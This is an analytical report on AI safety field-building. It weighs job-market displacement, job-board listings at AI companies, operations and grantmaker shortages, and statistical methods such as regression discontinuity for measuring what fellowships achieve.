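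Suppose 100 job seekers compete for 10 jobs, so each has a 10% chance. A programme then makes 50 of them twice as effective at searching, but employers still have only 10 jobs. The helped group now has a 13.3% chance each and the others 6.7%. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the programme raised employment by 6.7 percentage points. But the same number of people have jobs as before, and half of that difference comes from the fall in the other group's chances.

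The French results looked much like this. Eight months later, among people who had been out of work at the start, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same towns who were not. But those not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have one than people in towns without the programme. Relative to towns without the programme, the offer raised the chance of a stable job by only about 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, even the advantage over others in the same towns had disappeared after a year.

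The evidence for displacement is less certain than these averages suggest. The 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10% level, and it was clear among men but not among women, a difference the researchers had not predicted and could not fully explain. They also could not show that people did worse in towns where the programme reached more of their competitors, as would be expected if displacement was the cause, though the trial may have been too small to detect this. Crépon and colleagues also cite conflicting earlier studies. One, of a British programme for young unemployed people, found no significant harm to others, while a Danish one found signs of substantial harm.

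The trial is more convincing about when displacement occurs. It was strongest in weak labour markets and where graduates competed mainly with people like themselves. J-PAL puts the loss at 7.7 points in extremely competitive markets. This fits the economic model behind the study, in which firms' output is

*y* = *an*^α, with α between 0 and 1

where *n* is the number of workers and *a* is a constant. An extra worker adds α*an*^(α−1), and this amount shrinks as *n* grows because something else, such as management or equipment, is in fixed supply. Firms therefore do not create a new job for every person who searches harder. If each extra worker were as productive as the last, firms would open enough new posts to absorb them all, and nobody would lose out.

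Supervision is in fixed supply in AI safety. Junior applicants are numerous, have similar training and compete for posts that depend on a few senior people's time. These conditions are close to those in which the French programme did the most harm to other jobseekers. A referral that gets a recent fellow an entry-level job probably affects who gets the job more than how many people have one. This is a problem for Kairos's plan to headhunt junior candidates. Kairos may be right that nobody does this work, but displacement is most likely in this part of the market.

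Some safety organisations, however, leave senior posts empty for months because they would rather have nobody than the wrong person. Filling such a post with an acceptable candidate displaces no one, and if the new person can supervise, it also creates places for juniors. Finding candidates for senior posts is therefore the kind of matching most likely to enlarge the field. The French trial found no significant displacement outside its weakest labour markets, so growth in philanthropic funding also reduces displacement wherever organisations have the managers to turn money into jobs.

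The trial also counted stable jobs and weighted them equally, which is too narrow a measure for AI safety. A safety organisation may gain a lot from hiring the best candidate instead of the runner-up, even though the number of jobs stays the same. The runner-up may do good safety work elsewhere, or give up and return to an old career. To find out which, a matching service would have to track the applicants who lost out to its candidates.

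The French design would be difficult to repeat in AI safety, which is closer to one international job market than to 235 separate ones. Researchers could still randomly choose which applicants to refer and compare their careers with those of the rest. But if both groups want the same few jobs, the comparison will count jobs that referred applicants take from the others as gains from the referrals, as in the example of the 10 jobs.

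### Jobs at AI companies

Who would otherwise take a job also matters in a dispute about which jobs belong on the 80,000 Hours board. In July 2024, Raemon argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI had shown itself too manipulative and reckless to deserve free recruitment. Raemon's evidence included the company's failure to give its team working on superhuman AI the computing power it had promised, and agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it. Raemon accepted that some people might do good work there, but they would need unusual political skill and a clear plan, and a public list cannot select for either.

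The board's manager replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing catastrophe, but he saw the board as a list of useful jobs, not an endorsement of the employers. The board had already cut OpenAI's listings to information security and direct safety work. He thought the security jobs were worth doing even at a reckless company, because everyone is safer if outsiders can't steal its models. The board also attached a note to jobs at the leading AI companies, linking to an article on whether to work at one, and reworded the note after the discussion.

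Raemon then asked how the board would know if a company called work "alignment" when it mainly improved the company's products. The manager relied largely on how each team described its purpose, and said he would reconsider if a team's published research did not match. Checking published research is reasonable for a research team, but it works less well for teams that publish little, and it can only reveal a problem after people have taken the jobs.

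Another reader asked what a listing could add when OpenAI was already so well known. The reader argued that anyone capable of improving safety there would already know it was hiring, so a listing would mainly influence people who were unsure whether to apply and would take it as a sign that 80,000 Hours approved. This objection is hard to answer by saying that the board does not endorse employers. The value of a listing for a little-known organisation is mostly the news that a job exists, but for OpenAI it is mostly 80,000 Hours' opinion that the job is worth having, along with some help finding the relevant vacancies among hundreds of others.

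Defenders of the listings often answer that someone will fill these jobs anyway, so it is better if that person cares about safety. If so, a listing matters only to the extent that its reader would do the job differently from whoever else would get it, which reduces both any harm it does and its benefit. 80,000 Hours, however, has said that it would not list a job it considered harmful in the hope that one of its users would do less damage than someone else. Its case depends on the jobs being good in themselves, and many of them are open to the objection that safety staff help companies release models sooner.

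As of late 2026, 80,000 Hours still has a policy of judging each job separately from the employer. It says that listing a job does not mean it approves of the employer's mission or other vacancies, and that it almost never makes sense to take a job that directly causes a lot of harm for the sake of some greater good. It also warns that working somewhere harmful can change a person's values. In November 2026, it listed 39 jobs at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It labelled each company's listings as limited to safety, policy and security. It also listed 11 jobs at Apollo Research and 17 at FAR AI, an independent safety research organisation.

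The label covers more than security and direct safety work, the only kinds of OpenAI job the board would list in 2024. Policy jobs are the hardest to judge from an advertisement, since a company's policy staff may help governments write sensible rules or lobby against them. 80,000 Hours has too many vacancies to investigate each one closely, but 95 is a manageable number. It could ask people who took such jobs through the board a year later what they were working on, and stop listing teams whose work turned out to be something else.

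## Operational and management hires

The testing organisation could hire Nadia only after its founder had met an operations manager. Job boards and candidate searches can help fill such posts, but a funder needs a reason to pay for a manager when the same money would pay for another researcher.

### What an operations manager adds

If an organisation employs nobody to handle payroll, contracts, visas and hiring, its researchers do this work, usually slowly and on a researcher's salary. A good head of operations frees their time and also lets the organisation take on more people, because somebody now has time to recruit them and get them started.

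Suppose that the testing organisation has eight researchers who each spend a fifth of the week on this kind of work. These figures are invented. A head of operations who took over all of it would free

8 × 0.2 = 1.6 researcher-years every year

For one salary, the organisation gets the equivalent of 1.6 extra researchers who already know its projects and need no supervision. If two of the eight researchers are supervisors, and a newcomer takes up a tenth of a supervisor's week, those two get back enough time to supervise four newcomers. If they used it for that, the gain in research time would fall to 1.2 researcher-years. In practice the gain would be lower, because researchers have to keep doing some of the work themselves, such as judging whether a candidate can do research.

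A funder who pays the manager's salary gets this benefit whoever takes the job, but one who pays for a programme to train or find operations managers gets only the improvement over what the organisation would have done without it.

| What the organisation would have done otherwise | Researcher-years the programme adds in the first year |
|---|---|
| Left the post empty all year | 1.6 |
| Hired an equally good outsider four months later | 0.5 |
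| Hired an outsider immediately who freed 15% of researchers' time instead of 20% | 0.4 |
| Hired an equally good outsider immediately | 0 |

In the last case the hire was still well worth making, but the programme contributed nothing to it. The argument for special programmes therefore depends on whether people from other sectors can do these jobs.

### Hard ops and soft ops

In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, published in April 2026, Kairos and Constellation say that how much an operations hire needs to know about AI safety depends on the job. They distinguish "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft ops", such as programme management and talent management. An employer can usually fill a hard-ops post with an experienced professional who knows nothing about AI safety. They argue that soft ops requires commitment to the mission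 and enough knowledge of the field to notice opportunities that an outsider would miss. For example, the person who chooses a fellowship's mentors needs to know whose research is worth learning.

The backgrounds of people who have moved in from other sectors partly support this distinction. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists* introduces three speakers for a 2026 panel on such careers. Joping Chai, who manages people and operations at Apollo Research, came from consulting, e-commerce and the Singapore government. Yordanos Asmare, who leads people operations at FAR.AI, previously spent more than a decade in venture capital, start-ups and charities. Both jobs combine human resources, which is hard ops, with recruitment, which is closer to soft ops. Helena Tran has the most clearly soft-ops job, managing a residency for generalists, and she had already founded a university AI safety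 group. However, this is a very small sample, and the speakers were chosen for a careers event.

The interviews in *AI safety is maturing* include a clearer counterexample. One organisation hired a senior professional with no experience of AI safety to manage its relations with outside institutions, which is not back-office work. The new hire learned enough about the field within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. Another interviewee, who had done more hiring than the others, thought experience at other nonprofits was the best sign of a good operations candidate. Hiring insiders also caused problems at one organisation, where people without an operations background were running operations and others had to correct their work.

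Some employers have had the opposite experience. One reader of the Kairos and Constellation article, whose organisation had run a course on evaluations, struggled with outside hires because knowledge of the field mattered a lot. That organisation found many of its best people by watching which volunteers got things done. Interviewees in *AI safety is maturing* disagreed about research managers. One thought a strong project manager who did not know the research would struggle, while another thought seniority mattered more.

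It seems most likely that field knowledge matters for jobs that involve choosing people or projects, and that an experienced manager can often learn it on the job. Nobody seems to have compared how insiders and outsiders perform in the same kind of job, so this could be wrong.

Employers and advisers may also ask for knowledge of AI safety and commitment to it where the distinction implies that neither is necessary. *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026) is a first-hand account by a freelance web designer who spent six months on voluntary projects, including redesigning one organisation's events page and completely rebranding another's website. This work doesn't require a theory of AI risk, but advisers recommended a course on AI safety, and people at a conference suggested doing more to signal commitment to the cause. By June 2026 the designer had some promising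 leads but no paid contract.

The designer had also repeatedly heard that writing in public about AI safety would help. A reader who was trying to hire generalists doubted this and said candidates should demonstrate success at the job they want. Another reader thought the whole problem was too many applicants and too little money. One designer's experience is too little evidence to tell whether that is right. But organisations that accept skilled work for free have little reason to pay for it, and their need for it will not show up as a vacancy.

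### How scarce generalists are

The most quoted evidence of a shortage comes from the same Kairos and Constellation article. It reports that research vacancies at many organisations drew dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research vacancies drew hundreds of applications but often only 0 to 5 from people who met the core requirements. The article lists managers, founders, chiefs of staff and communications specialists among the hardest people to find. It also counts about seven fellowships for non-research careers, with around 300 fellows in 2026, compared with at least 2,000 in research fellowships.

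According to the article's notes, the seven programmes train journalists, founders, policy staff, communicators and organisers of university groups. None specialises in operations, so few of the 300 fellows are training to be a head of operations. The authors drew the applicant numbers from their own hiring and from anecdotes from organisations they do not name. They had also talked to about 30 senior leaders in six months.

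Most of these organisations had recently tried to fill posts that required more knowledge of AI safety than a BlueDot course provides. The figure of 0 to 5 therefore applies to those posts and is little guide to how hard it is to hire, for example, an accountant. Kairos was also launching a programme to meet the need it described, but it trains researchers too, through SPAR, so it had no obvious interest in reporting that additional researchers were becoming less valuable.

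Employers' requirements could create much of this shortage, because each one shrinks the pool left by the others. Suppose that 400 people apply for a post, of whom 15% are competent enough, 30% are strongly committed to the mission and 5% know the field well. If these traits are independent, the number who have all three is

400 × 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.9

Without the requirement to know the field, it is 18. The percentages are invented, and in reality people who know the field are more likely to be committed to it, so the employer would gain less by dropping the requirement. But it would still have more people to choose from and could teach the new hire what they lacked. If the teaching takes two months, hiring such a person now is better than waiting six months for someone who already knows the field, unless outsiders fail much more often.

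The requirement also tends to prolong the shortage, since people learn the field mostly by working in it. Kairos and Constellation acknowledge that organisations won't give untested juniors important operational jobs and that juniors have nowhere else to prove themselves. Low pay is less likely to explain the shortage, at least at Kairos, which advertised its senior posts in 2026 at $140,000 to $195,000, and up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

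An employer could test at little cost whether a job requires knowledge of the field. It could give the five best applicants who lack that knowledge a week's paid reading, then the same work test as the usual shortlist. If they did as well as the shortlist, the requirement was keeping good people out. If they made mistakes that an insider would have avoided, the employer would know which knowledge the job needs and could describe it in the next advertisement.

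### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation created the Generator Residency to give generalists somewhere to prove themselves. It first ran from 15 June to 28 August 2026 at Constellation's offices in Berkeley. Residents spent the first few weeks meeting people in the field and writing project proposals. They then carried out a project, alone or in a group, with a budget and an experienced mentor. Some could stay for another three months. Employers can look at a resident's project, much as research employers can look at a fellow's paper.

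The organisers describe the first cohort's projects in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. Several residents did the kind of work that organisations say they cannot hire for:

- Matt Handzel was chief of staff at a new organisation, where he wrote job descriptions, set up its hiring system and approached candidates.
- Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety about their difficulties, then wrote and piloted a course in managing people.
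- Bryan Sukidi worked on Talent Commons, the shared database of candidates.
- Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised a three-day workshop in September for experienced professionals who were considering a move into AI safety.

Employers have good reason to want people who can produce these outputs, but the outputs do not show whether the residents got jobs. Kairos has called the first cohort "successful" but has not published how many residents found work. The organisers aimed to place most of the residents who wanted jobs within 12 months of the end, so the results cannot be fairly judged until late August 2027. A useful report would give the number who were looking for work, because leaving out everyone who stopped looking would make the placement rate seem higher than it was.

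The residency may do more for field-building than for operations. Many of the 27 worked on events, university groups or career programmes, and at least one built research tools. The residency also mainly serves people early in their careers, so it is unlikely to produce many heads of operations soon. The workshop for experienced professionals is better aimed at filling those senior roles, but in three days it can only introduce people to the field and some employers.

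### Founders and grantmakers

Funders also want more founders. Luke Muehlhauser, now a managing director at Coefficient Giving, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that dozens of projects need someone to start them, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. This shows that Coefficient has more ideas than people to carry them out, but not how many capable people would start an organisation if offered money. No incubator seems to have published figures on its shortage of good founders.

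A shortage of founders can also come from a shortage of grantmakers, who find, assess and recommend projects for funding. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. Coefficient funded them to start an organisation, and the grantmaker Catherine Brewer thinks the grant would probably not have happened if Coefficient had been slower or had fewer grantmakers.

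A former Coefficient grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time as AI safety grantmakers, but spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. The main funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, or $31 million to $62 million per grantmaker. In 2025, the same number of grantmakers would have handled $9 million to $19 million each. Grantmakers look less scarce relative to the size of the field, which had about 1,100 people in late 2025, or one grantmaker for every 18 to 37 people.

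Muehlhauser says that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned, so when a strong candidate declines, it often hires nobody instead. If so, replacement is much less of a concern than in junior research jobs. But he was writing to attract applicants. 80,000 Hours makes the same case, and discloses that Coefficient is its main funder and that the article's author used to work at Coefficient. Coefficient's actions are more persuasive than these claims. It closed one call for proposals to free staff for other grants, and extended its application deadline for new grantmakers because too few people had applied.

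The writer Scott Alexander replied that the advertisement might be hiding its real requirements. Another grantmaker had told him that the job needed roughly six or more years of experience, in which case thousands of bright people would waste their time applying. He also named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient didn't just give them the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people, sometimes including Alexander, for a month or two to give away millions of dollars based on fairly simple judgements.

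Muehlhauser answered that Coefficient had hired several successful grantmakers straight from university, though another reader pointed out that all those he named had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser also gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have room for more money: Coefficient might not have had time to reassess it, the organisation might want other donors, or the extra spending might do some good but less than Coefficient's other options. Hiring more grantmakers would solve only the lack of time. Coefficient also increasingly identifies a gap and looks for a founder to fill it, which takes far more staff time per dollar than responding to applications.

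A grantmaker adds much less than the amount they direct. By Muehlhauser's own account, without the extra grantmaker the money would usually go out a year later. If delaying $30 million in grants by a year makes them do 20% less good, the grantmaker adds the equivalent of about $6 million in grants, before accounting for better or worse choices. The 20% is invented, and people who expect AI to overtake human researchers by 2028 would put it much higher.

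Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 could make grantmakers more valuable. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes. If 5% of the lower figure went to AI safety, it would double what the main funders expect to give in 2026.

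None of that money is certain. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, notes that Anthropic's giving depends on its share price and that the pledges are not binding. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and some will prefer global health or animal welfare. But a funder that waits for the money to arrive before training grantmakers will not have them ready in time. If donors gave large sums directly to established organisations, the field would need fewer grantmakers and more operations managers, because those organisations would have to hire people to use the money.

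Changing how grants work might reduce the number of grantmakers needed. *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) points out that applicants must now diagnose what the field lacks, design a project and offer to run it, and that grantmakers judge all three together. It proposes that strategists do the diagnosis and design, leaving grantmakers to decide only whether an applicant can carry out the plan. This would save time if one plan attracted many possible founders. But it would also require good strategists, who may be the same people funders are failing to hire as grantmakers.

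### How to assess these hires

A placement rate reflects little of an operations manager's value, which comes mostly through other people's work. Funders could instead ask the organisations they support for a few measures of capacity.

The time it takes to fill a post is the easiest measure to collect. An organisation would record when it began looking, when the new person started, how many applicants met each requirement and how many declined an offer. Without the last two figures, it would be hard to tell whether a long vacancy was due to scarce candidates, excessive standards or poor pay.

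Repeated advertising is a weaker sign. Kairos advertised for a head of operations or "founding generalist" to be its third employee, then advertised for a founding generalist again in autumn 2025 (Kairos, 2025). It had three employees in January 2026. An outsider counting advertisements cannot tell whether the first search failed, the second was for an additional post that was still empty in January, or somebody left.

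Researchers could measure the time a manager frees by recording their hours for two weeks before the manager arrives and for another two weeks six months later. If administrative work fell from 20% to 8% of the time of eight researchers, the manager would have freed about one researcher-year per year. These records are better than asking people how much time they have saved, since gratitude to the manager and poor memory may distort their answers. The records should list supervisors' hours separately, because an hour of a supervisor's time is more valuable to a field that is short of supervision.

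Staff retention matters because an operations manager who leaves can take much of the organisation's knowledge with them. One interviewee in *AI safety is maturing* joined a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to track down former staff to find out. A funder could ask how many operations staff remain after one and two years, and whether a colleague could run payroll from the written instructions alone.

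Comparing output before and after the hire is the measure closest to what funders care about, but also the easiest to misread, because organisations tend to hire managers when they have just raised money and are about to grow anyway. Kairos grew quickly in 2026 while it was raising its $50 million grant, and crediting an operations hire with that growth would mean crediting the manager with the grant's effects. Suppose a testing organisation completes six evaluations in the year before it hires a head of operations and ten in the year after. If similar organisations with similar new funding but no such hire went from six to nine, the best estimate of the manager's effect is one extra evaluation, rather than the four suggested by the before-and-after comparison.

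## Measuring what would have happened without the programme

A funder can judge the effect of hiring an operations manager by looking at similar organisations that did not hire one. Judging a fellowship the same way means comparing its participants with similar people who did not attend. In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety looked for such comparisons in the publications of 17 talent programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and Talos, and found none.

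### The audit and the replies

The auditor used AI to search for each programme's claims, then checked every figure against the live page.

| What the programme had published or done | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, or any follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Chosen its outcome measures before a cohort began | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
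| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

Programmes that discuss their counterfactual impact rely on participants' own judgement of it. In 2024, MATS asked alumni whether their publications would have happened without the programme. Such answers are "not a controlled estimate", according to an analysis of MATS's 2025 survey.

AI Safety Camp was the only programme to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. For its *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research looked up the careers of 101 participants, identified those who did more safety research after the camp, and judged which of them would have succeeded without it. Arb still had to guess what each person would otherwise have done, and warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety.

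A MATS staff member replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact and never published them. The audit therefore shows what outsiders can check, and funders may know more. The same person doubted that independent evaluators would do better than Coefficient, because few have the specialist knowledge needed to judge safety research. Others answered that a grantmaker's job is to choose the best available grant, which is different from measuring what a programme caused. The staff member then agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable but thought one would be hard to hire. Specialist knowledge matters much less for finding out whether rejected applicants also got safety jobs than for judging the quality of a fellow's research.

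The audit also prompted ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps and was not among the 17, to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good gave a response rate, estimated results for people who had not replied, included a full cost per outcome and stated its caveats. It had chosen its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the bootcamps ran. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would try to include one for its next cohort.

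A comparison group would help show whether a person would have entered the field anyway, so a measurement could replace the made-up 60% in the estimate for Nadia's fellowship. The other made-up figure is the chance that employers would have found someone as good, and only employers can supply the information to replace it.

### How an admission threshold can reveal an effect

Someone who had run BlueDot's courses wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so its organisers can never know which later steps they took because of it. Rejected applicants offer a way round this, since they were interested enough to apply. Most of them are weaker candidates than the people who got in. But near-miss applicants, who scored just below the admission threshold, are probably almost as good as those who scored just above it. A regression discontinuity design uses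 these two groups to estimate what the programme did:

1. Researchers define success before they look at any results. One sensible measure is full-time AI safety work 18 months after the admission decision.
2. They collect each past applicant's score, *S*, and the threshold for that round, *c*.
3. They find out what accepted and rejected applicants near the threshold were doing at 18 months.
4. They plot the share in safety work against the score, fit one line to the people below the threshold and another to those above it, and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold.

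In notation, they estimate

*Y* = *a* + τ*D* + *b*(*S* − *c*) + *dD*(*S* − *c*) + error

where *Y* is 1 if the person works in AI safety at 18 months and 0 if not, and *D* is 1 if the person scored at or above the threshold. The terms with *b* and *d* allow for the fact that stronger applicants do better anyway. The gap at the threshold is τ.

Some accepted people turn down their place, and some near-miss applicants get in from a waiting list. The gap in outcomes then understates the effect of attending, so researchers divide it by the gap in attendance. Suppose the lines reach the threshold at 57% in safety work from above and 45% from below, while attendance is 85% just above and 5% just below. The estimated effect of attending is

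(57 − 45) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 15 percentage points

This estimate is correct only if people just above and just below the threshold would have done equally well without the programme. That would be false if a selector had raised favoured applicants' scores from 69 to 70 to get them in. The estimate would also be wrong if something else changed at the same score, such as a referral to employers for everyone who passed. Dividing by attendance also assumes that an offer helps only people who accept it, which would be false if employers were impressed by an offer that the applicant had declined. The fitted lines also need roughly the right shape, because fitting two straight lines to a curve can show a jump at the threshold where there is none.

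Researchers can check for some of these problems. A cluster of applicants just above the threshold, with hardly any just below it, suggests that somebody adjusted the scores. If applicants just above the threshold already had more publications than those just below it when they applied, the two groups differed from the start.

An 18-month follow-up is awkward for MATS because some fellows will have only just finished. A fellow accepted in April starts in June and may stay on a funded extension until the end of the following August. By that October, the fellow has had little more than a month to find a job, while a near-miss applicant has had a year and a half. The comparison could therefore understate the programme's effect, though counting the extension as a safety job could overstate it. A second check at 36 months would help, and would also show how much of the effect comes from people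 entering the field sooner. If most of it does, a 15-point gap between the groups at 18 months might shrink to 3 points by 36.

### What similar studies have found

A Dutch grant for recent PhD graduates works much like a competitive fellowship. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants who ranked one or two places above the funding line with those one or two places below it. Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers, and 28% became full professors, compared with 19%. After eight years, the winners had raised about €180,000 more, not counting the original grant.

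However, Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the threshold. The grant apparently advanced careers without increasing measurable research output. An AI safety fellowship could do the same by giving people a line on their CV that employers trust. A study of fellowships should therefore measure research output as well as jobs.

Losing also put people off applying for the mid-career grant. Only 40% of the narrow losers applied, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. This complicates any threshold study, because such studies compare acceptance with rejection, whereas a funder wants to know what would happen without the programme. Suppose that 60% of narrowly accepted fellows and 45% of near-miss applicants end up in safety work, but that 50% of both groups would have done so without the programme. The study would report an effect of 15 percentage points, even though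 the programme raised the fellows' share by only 10 points and lowered the near-miss applicants' share by 5. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which costs nothing and might keep some of them from giving up.

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a much larger replication covering 109,624 applications to 14 programmes in Europe and North America, found a smaller effect. Among all applicants, 26% of those who had won early funding later won more, compared with 15% of those who had not. Among the 1,699 closest to the threshold, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the 11-point gap among all applicants therefore came from differences between the applicants, not from the grants. A fellowship that compared its alumni with everyone it had rejected would overestimate its effect for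 the same reason.

The replication also shows why researchers must follow every near-miss applicant. An earlier study had found that, among scientists who reapplied, those who had been narrowly rejected had more highly cited work than those who had narrowly won, which seemed to show that failure had made them stronger. The replication suggests a simpler explanation: rejected scientists tend to reapply only if their work is going well. In AI safety, a study that followed only near-miss applicants who reapplied would also pick out the most successful ones.

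Some programmes offer money, office space and training together, and a threshold study can sometimes separate their effects. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) used data on 3,258 applicants over seven rounds of Start-Up Chile, a government programme that gave young companies about $40,000 and shared office space. Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely than non-participants to raise money afterwards, but a comparison of companies near the threshold showed no significant effect.

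That result does not prove the money and office space were useless. Ranking above the threshold raised a company's chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points, because some high-ranked companies declined and officials sometimes preferred lower-ranked ones. With so little difference in participation, the estimated effects were very imprecise and even changed sign depending on the method.

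Companies already in the programme could also compete for extra guidance and introductions. About 8% of companies that judges scored from 3.1 to 3.5 got the extra help, compared with 54% of those scored from 3.6 to 4.0. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee estimated that the extra help raised a company's chance of securing further funding by 21 percentage points and roughly doubled its staff, from 0.9 to 1.8 employees. The evidence is suggestive at best. Only 59 companies received the help, and the funding result was significant at the 10% level but not after the researchers removed one influential company.

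Their method of collecting outcomes would suit AI safety well. They searched public web sources for all the applicants, whereas only 9% answered their survey. A similar search could cover rejected applicants who would never answer a programme's email.

### When the comparison group is different

Without a threshold, researchers can match each participant with a non-participant who has a similar degree, work history and previous involvement in AI safety. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 fellows and could supply the participants for such a study, but someone would have to assemble profiles of similar people who did not attend. Matching can't account for what profiles leave out, such as determination or what a mentor noticed in an interview. Near-miss applicants are a better source of matches than the general public because they at least wanted to attend.

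A study of a conference shows how difficult it is to find a suitable comparison group. Fodor and Tidmarsh surveyed attendees of a 2023 Australian conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, and people from its mailing list who did not attend. They asked both groups about their attitudes and behaviour around the time of the conference and again six months later. They subtracted the change among non-attendees from the change among attendees, a method called difference-in-differences.

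The groups differed from the start. Attendees had been to 5.7 events in the previous six months, compared with 3.1 for non-attendees, and had applied for relevant jobs more recently. Difference-in-differences can adjust for different starting points, but only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference. Students looking for a first job and settled professionals might well have changed by different amounts.

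Of the 20 things the survey measured, only donations changed significantly. Attendees gave A$43 more than before and non-attendees A$1,263 less, so the estimated effect was

43 − (−1,263) = A$1,306

Fodor and Tidmarsh did not trust the difference between attendees and non-attendees. Some non-attendees seemed to donate once a year, before the Australian tax year ends in June, so the first survey counted their gifts and the follow-up did not. When Fodor and Tidmarsh excluded donors who seemed to follow this pattern, the difference fell to A$341 and was no longer statistically significant.

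Finding no other changes is weak evidence that the conference had no effect, because only 78 people completed both surveys. In a discussion of the study, *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, one researcher calculated that it had about a 23% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 points on the survey's scales. It would have needed around 200 people in each group for an 80% chance. The events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports these locally organised conferences, added that it mainly aims for concrete changes of plan, such as a new job. It thinks much of the value often comes from a few such cases, which would hardly show up in average attitudes. Still, Fodor and Tidmarsh spent only about A$4,000 and 100 hours on the study, so a small programme could afford a similar one.

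### How many people a study needs

Suppose that 45% of near-miss applicants work in AI safety after 18 months and that a fellowship raises this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.15² ≈ 170 people in each group

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

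A discontinuity design needs several times more people than a simple comparison of group averages. It fits a line to the outcomes on each side of the threshold and compares the ends of the two lines, which are estimated less precisely than averages. If scores are evenly spread, each estimate has four times the variance, so the study needs four times as many people. Imperfect attendance increases the number further because it makes the gap harder to detect. If crossing the threshold raises attendance by 80 percentage points instead of 100, the gap in employment shrinks from 15 points to 12.

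| Design | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 170 |
| Discontinuity design, with everyone following the threshold | 680 |
| Discontinuity design, with an 80-point jump in attendance | About 1,060 |

No fellowship is large enough to do this alone. MATS had 631 alumni in August 2026, but that includes its strongest fellows, who were far above the threshold. ARENA admitted 27 people to its latest round, and LASR Labs takes 12 to 16.

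One MATS round is large enough for a rough, simple comparison between people who were offered places and people on the waiting list. In summer 2026, MATS made 126 offers and put 63 people on its waiting list, enough to detect a difference of about 21 percentage points between the groups. With two rounds of that size, a difference of 15 points would be detectable. But mentors ranked some of the 126 far above anyone on the waiting list, so part of any difference would reflect selection rather than the programme's effect.

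Programmes would therefore have to pool their data. Research fellowships expected to produce 2,000 or more graduates in 2026, so a year or two of applicants might be enough if most programmes took part. The result would be an average across programmes, so one excellent fellowship could hide several useless ones. The researchers would also need to match applicants across programmes' records, because somebody who narrowly missed a place at MATS may have attended LASR Labs instead.

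If many near-miss applicants find another fellowship, the comparison measures how much better the first programme is than the alternatives. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants (26%) had applied to MATS before, so some near-miss applicants will get into MATS later. Suppose 30% of near-miss applicants attend an equally good fellowship within the 18 months. A true effect of 15 points would then appear as 10.5, and even a simple comparison would need about 350 people in each group. More near-miss applicants would attend other fellowships if Talent Commons succeeded in passing them on to other programmes.

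### Scores, thresholds and the best participants

A study of MATS could use the cut-off in each mentor's ranking, between the last person to get an offer and the first who did not. The score MATS gives applicants is less useful because it only decides who can apply to mentors. MATS found that mentors almost never ranked applicants who had barely passed this stage, so passing it hardly changed their chance of attending. MATS places around 120 fellows with 100 or so mentors, so each ranking provides only one or two people on either side of the cut-off. Researchers would have to combine the rankings by counting places above or below each mentor's cut-off, as Bol and colleagues did for separate grant competitions.

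A discontinuity design does not require a shortage of places. Start-Up Chile had no fixed number of places for its extra help, and the threshold of 3.6 was an informal standard that Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee inferred partly from the data. This weakens an objection from someone who has selected participants for ML4Good, who said that thresholds are not always arbitrary. ML4Good might run a bootcamp for 15 people because 15 applicants met its standard, and would have admitted 25 if 25 had met it. The design does depend on selectors not moving the standard to let in a particular person. Writing the standard down before scoring begins would prevent that.

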